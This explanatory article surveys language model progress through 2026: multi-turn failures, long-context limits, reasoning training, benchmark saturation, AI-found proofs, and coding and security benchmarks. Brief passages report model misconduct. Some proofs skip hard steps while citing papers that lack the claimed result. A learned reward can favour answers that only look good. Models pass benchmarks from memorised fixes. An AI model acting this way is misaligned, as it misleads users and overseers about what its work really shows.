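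The same researchers also studied users who change their minds. Say a customer orders four bags for a total of $300, suggests making it two, then decides to stick with four. The answer should still be $300, but rejected suggestions like this lowered accuracy by a further 8 points, to 47.4%. Accuracy fell almost as much (7.5 points) when the whole exchange was in a single message, so spreading information over several messages can't be the only problem. Models seem to have trouble separating what a user has mentioned from what the user still wants.

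The model's own earlier replies cause some of the damage. In completed conversations, Li, Li and their co-authors replaced each of those replies with "Acknowledged" and had the model write the final answer again. On tasks scored as right or wrong, this corrected 51% of the failed answers but made 15% of the successful ones wrong. Rerunning a model also changes some outcomes, though a smaller control experiment found gains beyond that. Removing earlier replies helped a lot when the model had to call software tools but did harm in programming, where a draft is useful to build on.

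This suggests that users can reduce the problem by asking for a summary of everything they've requested so far and pasting it into a new chat. In the original experiment, restating all the details in a final message raised GPT-4o's score from 59% to 77%, still short of the 93% it got with the full instruction. Training can help more. *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) trained a model that saw a task piece by piece to match the output of a copy that saw the whole task in a single message. Models of 3 to 14 billion parameters recovered 92% to 100% of their single-message performance, so the decline doesn't look like a fixed limit of language models.

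Letting models look things up doesn't remove the decline either. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) gave ten models access to a searchable set of documents and found an average drop of 11.7% and a 47% rise in unreliability. Sometimes a vague message led to a poor search. At other times the search found the right documents, but the model failed to combine what it had learned over several messages.

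Scores also fall over the course of more natural conversations, but these results are harder to interpret. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), a benchmark of real patients' questions, GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 on the opening question to 59.0 on the first follow-up. In *ToolTurns* (2026), where models use software tools, Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 74.7% to 68.6% by the second follow-up. Follow-up questions may be harder, and the judge in the tool study didn't see the results of earlier tool calls, which could have made correct answers look unsupported.

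### Using a long context

A context window of a million tokens can hold months of chat, but a model may not use that much text well. One reason is that attention weights add up to 1, so every additional token takes some weight from the others. If the one token that matters scores 5 points above all the others, it gets about 13% of the weight among 1,000 tokens, since exp(5) is about 148, but only 0.015% among a million. It would need a lead of about 12 points to keep its 13%. A model therefore has to learn to pick out the relevant passage much more sharply as the text grows, and training on short texts rarely requires this.

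Models have become much better at finding a particular item in a long conversation. The MRCR v2 test measures this by hiding several similar items in a conversation and asking for one of them. The blog post *Latest Breakthroughs in Large Language Models 2026* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% with eight hidden items in February 2026, compared with 18.5% for the previous generation (The Focus Digital, 2026).

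Keeping track of changes is harder than finding a passage, because the outdated version is still in the text and looks just as relevant. In March, Gupta and Siegel (2026) reported in *MultiChallenge Update* that the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 82% on tasks that depend on something the user said earlier. On tasks that required revising an earlier answer correctly over several rounds, no model scored above 57.5%, and the average was about 38.5%.

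*Hy-MultiTurn* (July 2026), a benchmark of long dialogues, has similar examples from newer models. After a user revised a price several times, Gemini 3.1 Pro reported an old one. Grok 4.5 recalled that a user had a cat but failed to apply that fact correctly. It identified lilies as poisonous to cats but recommended other flowers that are also poisonous to them.

### Less-used languages

Most of the training text and human feedback behind these models is in English, including over 96% of InstructGPT's feedback data. InstructGPT still followed some instructions in other languages, so the effect of training on mostly English feedback carries over to some extent.

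Knowledge carries over less well. Besides the gap in performance between questions about American and Ethiopian culture, Bengio and colleagues cite an evaluation in 83 languages that found substantially lower performance in languages with little digital text and in those that don't use the Latin alphabet. Models also recall facts about poorer countries less accurately, and their step-by-step reasoning works better in languages with plenty of training text. Since most benchmarks are in English, developers can easily miss these weaknesses.

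Results are much better in some other languages. *CAPITU* (2026) tests whether models can follow a growing list of instructions over three messages in Brazilian Portuguese. GPT-5 mini got all three replies right in 96% of conversations, and Sabiazinho-4, a model specialised in Portuguese, did so in 87%. But Portuguese is an easy case because it has hundreds of millions of speakers. Finnish has only about five million, and *Cultural Competence in Context* reports that a language model has passed the Turing test in Finnish in Finland. However, a five-minute chat requires far less local knowledge than a quiz about everyday life, and Finland, a rich country, has far more online text per speaker than Ethiopia.

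## How models learned to reason before answering

A language model does roughly the same amount of computation for every token it produces, whether it is finishing "the cat sat on the" or answering an exam question. Each pass through the network takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter, and the number of layers limits how many calculations can build on one another. Hard questions often need more computation than a single pass can do.

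Writing out the steps gets around this limit. In the snowball problem from the last section, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes and he wants 60. To answer at once, a model has to convert the melting rate, subtract and divide before it produces its first token. If it writes out its working, it can produce "8 melt per hour", then "he gains 12 per hour", then "60 / 12 = 5 hours". Each line becomes part of the input for the next, so the model only has to get one small calculation right at a time. A 500-token solution also uses about 500 times as much computation as a one-token answer.

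### From prompting to training

In early 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google put eight examples, solved step by step, before each question. This raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model on GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems, from 18% to 57%. A few months later Takeshi Kojima and colleagues got a similar effect without examples by adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt.

Prompting alone didn't make models good at long problems, because errors add up. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has only a 37% chance of getting through 100 steps without a mistake. It needs to detect mistakes and go back to fix them, but most of its training text contains finished solutions without the false starts.

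OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1, previewed in September 2024, to write a long chain of reasoning before each answer. OpenAI reported that the model's accuracy rose both with more training and with more time spent reasoning. It didn't explain the training in detail, but the Chinese company DeepSeek described how it trained its own reasoning model, R1, when it released the model in January 2025.

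DeepSeek's most informative experiment was R1-Zero, a base model that practised on problems with checkable answers and saw no human-written solutions in post-training. Its score on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 16% to 71%. Without being told to, it began writing solutions of thousands of tokens instead of hundreds, and it increasingly went back to check earlier steps. Solutions with more checking were right more often, so the training made them more common. R1-Zero also mixed languages, which made its solutions hard to read, so DeepSeek first trained R1 on some readable examples.

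According to Bengio and colleagues, extra computation at the time of use has helped most with complex reasoning in mathematics, software engineering and science. In all these fields, a computer can check many of the answers.

### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

InstructGPT's training relied on a reward model that imitated human raters. When a mathematics problem has a known answer, a program can instead compare the model's final answer with it. For code, the program can run tests. These checks need so little computation that they can be repeated millions of times, and flattery does not raise the model's score.

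DeepSeek's algorithm is called group relative policy optimisation. For each problem, the model writes a group of G solutions, and the checker gives each one a reward r, for example 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The algorithm then calculates an "advantage" for each solution:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Here std is the standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards in the group vary. Suppose the model writes four solutions and only one is right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the right solution gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The algorithm adjusts the weights to make the tokens of the right solution more likely and those of the others less likely, in proportion to these numbers. It limits the size of each adjustment and, as in InstructGPT's training, penalises moving too far from an earlier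 version of the model.

If three of the four solutions are right, each right one gets only +0.58 and the wrong one gets −1.73, so a rare success has three times the effect of a common one. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. This makes very hard problems nearly useless for training. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has about a 4% chance of at least one success in four attempts, and a 15% chance in sixteen.

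Every token in a solution gets the same advantage. If the model makes a mistake but still reaches the right answer by luck, training reinforces the mistake too.

### One test after another

Reasoning models made benchmarks saturate faster. The scores below come from the developers or from the researchers who created the tests.

| Test | Content | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | 44% (GPT-3, 2020) | 86% (GPT-4, 2023) |
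| GPQA Diamond | PhD-level science, multiple choice | 39% (GPT-4, 2023) | 78% (o1, 2024) |
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 12% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 74% (o1, 2024) |
| FrontierMath | Unpublished problems written by mathematicians | Under 2% (all models, 2024) | 40% (GPT-5.2, 2025) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many fields | About 9% (o1, early 2025) | 38% (Gemini 3 Pro, late 2025) |

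MMLU mostly tests knowledge, and it was close to saturation before reasoning models existed. On GPQA and the AIME, by contrast, most of the gain came with o1. It scored higher on GPQA Diamond than experts with PhDs, who score about 70%. FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam were designed to stay difficult for longer, but scores on both rose by about 30 points or more in roughly a year.

All five tests require short answers that are easy to mark, but mathematicians mostly need proofs. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) collected ten problems for *First Proof Second Batch* that mathematicians had recently solved but not published, so no model could have seen the solutions. They ran four AI systems themselves, without human help during the runs, and had 30 experts grade the anonymous proofs much as journal reviewers would. For seven of the ten problems, at least one system produced an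 acceptable proof.

The proofs often covered routine steps in meticulous detail but skipped the hardest ones, sometimes by citing papers that didn't contain the claimed result. Several solutions to a problem written by Richard Schwartz followed one of his earlier papers, down to the labels in his argument, without crediting him. However, one system solved a problem about random processes with a new approach that impressed the referees.

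The same model, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, did better as the core of ProofCouncil, a scaffold built mainly at ETH Zurich. ProofCouncil can consult other models when it gets stuck (Howlett, 2026, *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*). In October the organisers repeated the test with ten new problems and newer models. The table combines their June report with the October results from First Proof (2026).

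| System | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's model alone | 5 of 10, for $117 | 7 of 10, for $36 |
| ProofCouncil | 7 of 10, for about $3,200 | 9 of 10, for $1,888 |

The two rounds used different problems, so they aren't strictly comparable, but the October problems allowed longer solutions and were probably not easier. Each October problem was solved by at least one system. A system based on Kimi K3, a model anyone can download, made major errors in every solution.

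### Proofs of open problems

By the end of November, after the two rounds of that test, AI had moved from problems people had already solved to some of the most famous unsolved problems.

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models fully solved 63% of these problems and proved special cases of another 27%. The models had attempted about 4,000 problems, so they fully solved about 6% of them. Each result took an average of three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14 others.

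One of the results concerned the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, states that all the nontrivial zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2. OpenAI's model proved that none has a real part above 7/8. On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the full hypothesis, found with Anthropic's Claude. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

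The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for mathematics. In Lean, every step of a proof is code, and a small program called the kernel accepts a step only if it follows from the rules of logic. Nobody has to read the whole proof to know that it is right, but people do have to check that it proves the right statement. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how they checked both the proof and the statement within a day. Dozens of people compiled the code, two tools confirmed that its final theorem matched a version of the hypothesis that experts had vetted, and several independently written checkers accepted the proof.

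On 26 October OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that their models had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long certain logic puzzles must take to solve. But according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), the version that OpenAI's models proved in Lean is weaker than the theorem the company announced. A proof checker can't detect that kind of mismatch, because the weaker theorem is also true, so someone still has to compare the two statements.

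The same day, OpenAI also announced a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, about the limits on how sharply and for how long waves can focus, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The local smoothing conjecture implies, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture about how little space is needed to turn a needle.

A month later, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P ≠ NP problem. The proofs concern the permanent, a number computed from an n × n table of numbers in almost the same way as the determinant, but without the minus signs. The determinant can be computed in a number of additions and multiplications that grows like a power of n, which can be written as exp(k log n) for some fixed k. Anthropic's proof shows that the permanent needs a number of operations that grows at least like exp(c (log n)^(4/3)),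 and OpenAI's has 5/4 in place of 4/3, as Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Both minimums eventually exceed every power of n because log n is raised to a power greater than 1. The best known method takes about 2ⁿ operations, far more than either minimum, so the number actually needed is still unknown.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson doesn't expect direct practical uses from the October results. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), he argues that practical uses would come after people understood the new ideas and built on them. OpenAI likewise described its later manuscripts as "a form of raw research data".

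### The falling cost of a given score

Older abilities have become very cheap. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimated for the research group Epoch AI that, across five tests of mathematics, science and games, the lowest cost of reaching a given score fell by 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year.

In January 2025, scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond cost about 30 cents a question with an OpenAI reasoning model. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for 0.04 cents a question. That drop is much faster than 13-fold a year, but Roodman and Bye found that costs fall fastest just after a model first reaches a score, at about 75-fold a year, and that the decline slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. This may be because companies can charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up.

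Other estimates are lower. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found a fall of five- to tenfold a year, and cites earlier work with rates from about 3-fold to 24-fold on two mathematics tests. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) found that quality-adjusted prices of AI services roughly halved each year. Zhu also found that the price per completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models' token use rose faster than token prices fell. This is compatible with Roodman and Bye's result, because an answer as good as last year's costs far less, but many buyers now pay for a better one that takes much more computation.

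### Does the training add ability?

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce what a model already produces at least occasionally, so it is unclear whether it teaches models to solve new problems or just makes them more consistent at problems they could already solve.

Yue and colleagues (2025) argued for the second view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. Models trained on checkable answers did better than their base models when k was small, but the base models overtook them with enough attempts.

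Suppose, for example, that a base model solves each of two problems 10% of the time. After training, it solves one 90% of the time and never solves the other. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 10% to 45%. With 50 attempts, though, the base model would almost certainly solve both problems, and the trained model only one. Yue and colleagues found that the range of problems a model could solve often narrowed in this way as training went on, and that the base model could already produce the trained models' solutions. Training a model on a stronger model's solutions did add new ways of reasoning.

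Some of the correct answers could be lucky guesses. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses would include the right one about 63% of the time. Yue and colleagues checked some solutions by hand and found valid reasoning in them, so guessing explains only part of the result.

Other researchers attribute this limit to how the models were trained, not to reinforcement learning itself. In 2025 a team at Nvidia trained a small model for much longer, on more varied tasks, and reported that it solved some puzzles its base model never solved, however many attempts the team gave it. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum can also take a model beyond its base. This may be because, under the advantage formula, a model learns nothing from a problem it never solves. Practice on easier problems may raise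 its success rate on a hard one from zero to a few per cent, and it can then learn from the hard one too.

Epoch AI's *how persistent is the inference cost burden* accepts that when a model can already solve a task, extra attempts or longer answers are often more efficient than extra training. But it argues that reinforcement learning also lets models do some tasks that they couldn't do before, however much computation they used when answering, largely because they learn to use longer outputs well.

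Suppose a proof takes 100 steps and a base model gets each one right 80% of the time. It would complete the proof about once in five billion attempts. If training raises the rate to 99% per step, it would succeed 37% of the time. The base model could in principle already produce the proof, but far too rarely to be useful, so making existing skills more reliable can amount to a new ability on long problems.

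The proofs of 2026 fit this explanation but can't settle the dispute. The models that produced them also had more pre-training and better scaffolds than those of 2025, and nobody has published what their base models could do. The referees' comments in the second First Proof round support both sides. Systems did best on problems that resembled published results, but they sometimes found arguments that differed from the human solutions. The proofs do show that models trained this way can do more than repeat solutions people have already found.

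### Answers that are hard to check

Because the training depends on a reliable check, it should improve models most on tasks where one exists. Lean has extended such checks from final answers to whole proofs, especially as AI gets better at translating ordinary proofs into code, a change that Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* covers. But no comparable tool can check whether an explanation is clear, a business plan is sensible or a joke is good. Developers can have another model grade such work, but this brings back the problem that a learned reward can favour answers that merely look good.

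Referees in the October First Proof round scored correctness, writing and credit to earlier work separately, so these skills can be compared on the same solutions. ProofCouncil got nine of ten problems right, but a third of its responses received negative average scores for their writing. GPT-6 Astra got seven right, and only four of its ten solutions had adequate citations. This pattern is consistent with training that rewards correct answers more than anything else, although developers may also have put less effort into good mathematical writing. Citations had improved substantially since June, so skills that are harder to check can also improve.

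Progress on such tasks should therefore continue, but more slowly. Written reasoning has brought smaller gains on some visual tasks, and slower progress may also show up in tests of judgment. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the organization tried six models on its own staff's work in November, and none met its standard for an employee. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on its index of benchmark results.

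## How models write software

A computer can check code by running it, which makes it easy to train models to program and to test how well they do it. But code that passes its tests isn't always code that a software project would want.

### Single functions and pass@k

In 2021 OpenAI created Codex by training models from the GPT-3 family on 159 gigabytes of Python code from GitHub, a website where programmers share their work. A version of Codex powered the programming assistant GitHub Copilot.

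Researchers had often scored generated code by how closely it resembled a reference solution, which is a poor guide because very different programs can do the same job. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, ran the code instead. Their test set, HumanEval, has 164 problems, which they wrote by hand because GitHub already contained solutions to many published ones. For each problem, the model is given the first line of a Python function and a description of what the function should do. The function it writes must pass every test for that problem, with an average of 7.7 tests per problem. One problem is to add up the odd numbers in the even positions of a list, counting from zero, so that [5, 8, 7, 1] gives 12. The largest Codex model solved this problem 17% of the time.

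With one attempt per problem, Codex solved 28.8% of the HumanEval problems and GPT-3 solved none. With 100 attempts per problem, Codex solved 70.2% at least once. If every problem had been equally hard, ten attempts would have been enough to solve 97% of them, but Codex solved some problems nearly every time and others almost never.

Codex's scores of 28.8% and 70.2% are its pass@1 and pass@100, the measure from the last section. The obvious way to find pass@k is to make k attempts and see whether any passes, but the result depends heavily on luck. Chen and colleagues generated a larger number of samples, n, counted the c correct ones, and calculated

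pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is the share of all possible choices of k samples that contain only wrong ones. Suppose a model writes 10 samples and 3 are correct. For k = 1, 7 of the 10 choices are wrong, so pass@1 is 0.30. For k = 5, there are 252 possible choices and 21 of them contain no correct sample, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. The benchmark's score is the average over all problems. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out, a single batch of 200 samples is enough to calculate pass@1, pass@10 and pass@100.

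A simpler formula, 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, gives 0.83 in the same example and is too low on average. For instance, if a model solves a problem half the time, its true pass@2 is 0.75. With two samples, the simpler formula gives 0, 0.75 or 1 for zero, one or two correct, which averages 0.625 over many repetitions. The proper formula gives 0 if neither sample is correct and 1 otherwise, which averages 0.75, the true value.

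A high pass@100 is only useful to someone who can tell which of the 100 attempts is right. A version of Codex with extra training on correct functions solved 37.7% of the problems in one attempt and 77.5% in 100. When the researchers picked the attempt with the highest average log-probability per token, without running the tests, it was right for 44.5% of the problems.

### How a coding agent fixes a bug

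Professional programmers more often change a few lines in a project with thousands of files than write an isolated function. Most of the work is finding the right lines. A model needs tools to find and change them, so it works as an agent.

Django, a popular toolkit for building websites, once had a bug that made it accept usernames ending with a line break. An agent fixing this bug starts with the bug report and a copy of the code. The project is too big to read in full, so the model requests a search for "UsernameValidator", and the scaffold runs it and returns the matching lines. The model then requests the file that defines the two username validators. Each validator checks usernames against a pattern that ends with a dollar sign. In Python, a dollar sign matches both the end of the text and the spot just before a final line break.

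Before changing anything, a careful agent writes a short script that submits a username with a line break and confirms that Django accepts it. It then replaces the dollar sign in both patterns with \Z, which matches only the very end of the username, and reruns the script along with the project's existing tests. If something fails, the scaffold adds the error message to the model's input, and the model revises its change. An agent can repeat this cycle hundreds of times on a hard job.

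On such jobs the transcript can outgrow the context window. The model usually summarises its work so far and continues from the summary, but each summary can lose details, such as why an earlier fix failed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes an experimental alternative in which the model keeps notes and can search the full text of its earlier work.

### Real bug reports as a benchmark

SWE-bench, which Carlos Jimenez and colleagues published in 2023, turned bugs like this into test questions. They collected 2,294 problems that programmers had reported and fixed in 12 open-source Python projects. For each one, a model gets the report and the code as it was before the fix, and has to write a change that solves the problem. Software then runs two sets of tests on the changed code. Some tests failed on the old code and should pass once the bug is gone. The others already passed, and are there to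 check that the change hasn't broken anything else. The change has to pass all the tests, and the model doesn't see any of them.

The best model at the time, Claude 2, solved about 2% of the problems. It had to write its change in one go, from files that a search program had selected. In 2024 the SWE-agent scaffold let GPT-4 search, edit and run code in a loop, and GPT-4 solved 12.5%.

Some of the problems were unfair, for example because the report was too vague or the tests rejected correct fixes. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them, with three engineers per problem, and released the 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified. It became the standard test of coding agents.

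| Date | Best published score, approximately | Set |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 2% | Full SWE-bench |
| Spring 2024 | 12.5% | Full SWE-bench |
| August 2024 | 33% | Verified |
| August 2025 | 75% | Verified |
| February 2026 | 81% | Verified |
| June 2026 | 95% | Verified |

The consultancy Digital Applied (2026) reported the last score, which is Claude Fable 5's. Small differences between developers' scores mean little, because the developers didn't all use the same problems. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* notes that GPT-5's score covers 477 of the 500 problems and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's covers 489, because some wouldn't run on the developers' computers. If the 23 problems left out of GPT-5's score had counted as failures, it would have been about 71.5% instead of 74.9%.

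### How the standard test lost its value

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it had helped to create. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) cites faulty tests and contamination as the reasons.

To look for faulty tests, OpenAI took the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs and had at least six engineers review each one. They found serious faults in about 82 of the problems (59.4%). Most often, the tests required a detail that was not in the bug report. In one problem, from a tool called Pylint, the tests import a function named "get_annotation", so a model that fixes the bug without creating that function will fail the tests. Other tests covered more than the bug described. A problem from the mathematics package SymPy describes one bug, but its tests come from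 a change that fixed three, so a model that fixes only the one described also fails. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that only 5% to 10% of the whole set was faulty. The faulty problems OpenAI found make up 16% of the set, and its audit did not examine the problems that o3 solved reliably.

OpenAI looked for contamination by having GPT-5 question three other models about the benchmark for up to 15 turns per problem. All three could reproduce some of the original fixes or the exact wording of some problems. Given only the ID number of the Django username problem, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the old and new patterns and the line numbers of the change. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the report did not ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included a statement that Django had added such a setting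 around version 4.1.

OpenAI published examples of this but did not estimate how many points contamination had added to scores. Its audit allows a rough check. If 82 of the 500 problems are faulty, a model that solved only the other problems would score about 84%. Fable 5 scored 95%, so it failed about 25 problems and must have solved at least 57 of the faulty ones. Some of these may have been very hard rather than impossible, and a good programmer can sometimes guess a function's name from the project's naming conventions. But memory of the published fixes probably explains much of the result.

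OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, a set of longer tasks, 731 of which are public. The best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Fable 5 again scored highest, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 69.2% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 58.6%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and retracts the recommendation.

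The evidence that SWE-bench Pro is flawed looks solid, although OpenAI, whose model was well behind on it that June, had some interest in finding fault. Five engineers reviewed each suspicious task and judged 249 of the benchmark's 731 tasks to be broken. A separate review by AI agents and a researcher found 200. Some of these tasks help models because their tests are so thin that an incomplete fix can pass. By either count, roughly a quarter of the benchmark has some other fault, such as overly strict tests or instructions that leave out a requirement. Fable 5 failed only a fifth of the benchmark, so it must have passed some of the tasks with these other faults.

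### Newer tests and current scores

Developers now report results on a changing set of harder tests. Terminal-Bench gives agents tasks to complete through a computer's command line, including some outside ordinary programming, such as scientific analysis and writing formal proofs. Version 3.0 was introduced because scores on the earlier version were nearing the maximum. According to Terminal-Bench, Fable 5 scored 83.8% on version 2.1 and 33.8% on version 3.0. The harder version also separated models better, with Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 growing from 4.9 percentage points to 12.7.

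The next version, 4.0, came out in August 2026. Its developers raised the time limit to eight hours for every task, repaired 19 tasks and removed eight, including two that every current family of models could solve every time. They plan to keep updating Terminal-Bench in this way. Fable 5 scored 44.5% on version 4.0, almost 11 points higher than the same model scored on 3.0. Other settings may have differed between the two runs, but it would be a mistake to treat a gain of this size as progress without checking that both scores come from the same version.

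The table shows results that OpenAI published with GPT-6 Astra in September. DeepSWE and FrontierCode both use changes to real software projects, and FrontierCode also grades the quality of the code.

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 57.9% | 37.3% | 55.8% | 52.6% | 19.1% |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 74.1% | 72.7% | 67.4% | 73.7% | 73.8% |
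| FrontierCode 1.1, Main | 53.3% | 47.5% | 50.9% | 53.4% | 43.6% |

Two models can perform about equally well on one programming test and very differently on another. Gemini 3.8 Flash nearly ties with GPT-6 Astra on DeepSWE but scores only a third as high on Terminal-Bench. A company that relies on just one of these tests could easily choose the wrong model.

By November the best scores were higher. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports results on two newer tests of coding agents. On FrontierSWE v2, Fable 5.2 scored 69.9%, GPT-6 Astra 65.5%, Opus 5.5 62.3% and Gemini 4 Carbon 61.2%. On FrontierCode 2.0, Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, Opus 5.5 45.5%, GPT-6 Astra 42.8% and Gemini 4 Carbon 41.1%. Fable 5.1, the model that Fable 5.2 replaced, scored 32.4% on FrontierCode 2.0. The two companies' FrontierCode figures come from different versions of the test, so they can't be combined into a trend.

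### Working code that maintainers reject

An open-source project has maintainers, experienced programmers who decide which proposed changes to accept. They read the code as well as test it, because they will have to work with it for years.

*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), a study by the evaluation organisation METR, found that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for how strict they were with human work. (A "PR", or pull request, is a proposed change, and merging it means accepting it.) Four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed the changes as they would in their normal work, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. The study covers 296 AI-written changes by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet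 4.5.

METR adjusted the models' acceptance rates because maintainers don't always agree with one another, or even with their own past decisions. When it had maintainers review 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had accepted years before, they accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted got an adjusted score of 50%. On average, the adjusted scores were 24 percentage points below the scores from automatic tests, compared with 35 points without the adjustment.

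Some rejections were about style, such as wordy code or code that ignored the project's conventions. But as The Decoder stresses, many were for code that did not work properly, because it either failed to solve the reported problem or broke something else, and the tests missed it. The reasons varied by model. GPT-5's code quality was substantially weaker than that of Anthropic's models. Most of the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality.

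The comparison with people isn't quite fair to the models. They had one attempt, while a human programmer usually gets comments and revises. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human fixes. But METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which they would normally require. METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every change that failed the automatic tests, so the true gap is slightly smaller if they would have accepted a few. When METR checked 27 issues, it found only one where the tests had rejected a valid change. OpenAI found unfair tests far more often, but it looked only at problems that a strong model kept failing, where unfair tests are most likely.

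The newest model in the study dates from September 2025. METR found weak evidence that acceptance was improving more slowly than test scores, but the difference largely disappeared when it counted only models that were the best when released. So the study doesn't settle whether the gap between acceptance and test scores is growing or shrinking.

FrontierCode measures this kind of quality in newer models. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, worked with maintainers of 36 open-source projects. The maintainers wrote 150 tasks, spending over 40 hours on each, and listed what they would look for in a solution. Some criteria are "blockers", and a solution that fails any of them scores zero. A solution that passes every blocker gets a weighted score that also covers lesser criteria, such as readability.

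In one task, a program prints warnings in many places, and the model has to write a function, LOG_WARNING, and use it for every warning. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used it for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines the old way. The output is identical today, so ordinary tests would pass. But if someone later changes LOG_WARNING to send warnings to a file, only the first line of a long warning will go there. The purpose of the task was to have one place that controls all warnings, so the maintainer made this a blocker, and Opus 4.8 got a zero.

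At the launch in June, Opus 4.8 led with 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks. Within days, Fable 5 scored 29.3%. The share of solutions that meet all the blockers is at least as high as these scores, because a solution can meet every blocker and still lose points for lesser faults. Cognition keeps the tasks secret to avoid contamination, so outsiders can't audit them as OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro.

### Security flaws

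A program can also work for its users and still be dangerous to run. For example, a model might write a login page that builds a database query by pasting in whatever the visitor types as a name. The page works for ordinary names and passes the usual tests. But an attacker can type database code instead of a name, and the database may run it and reveal everyone's records. Programmers have known for decades how to prevent this, but much of the code on the internet, and so in training data, still has the flaw.

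In 2021, Hammond Pearce and colleagues tested GitHub Copilot on 89 programming scenarios in which security mistakes are likely. About 40% of the 1,689 programs it produced were vulnerable.

BaxBench, a 2025 benchmark, has models write the server side of web applications, which anyone on the internet can reach. Its 392 tasks combine 28 scenarios with 14 programming frameworks. It tests each program in ordinary use and then carries out real attacks on it. The best model in the original study, OpenAI's o1, produced working programs for 62% of the tasks. Averaged across models, the attacks succeeded against about half of the working programs.

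Agents working in large projects did even worse on SusVibes, another benchmark from 2025. Its 200 feature requests had all led human programmers to write vulnerable code. SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet produced working code for 61% of them, but only 10.5% of its solutions both worked and were secure. Adding hints about the likely flaw to the requests didn't solve the problem. Because the benchmark includes only requests where people had already gone wrong, the flaw rate in everyday work is probably much lower.

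Models have since become far better at attacking software. Without its safeguards, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, compared with 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that knows this much could presumably find many flaws in its own code if asked to look, and OpenAI lets users of the released version have it review and repair code. But measuring how often the model leaves a flaw when a user asks for a login page without mentioning security requires a test like BaxBench.

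### What the tests leave out

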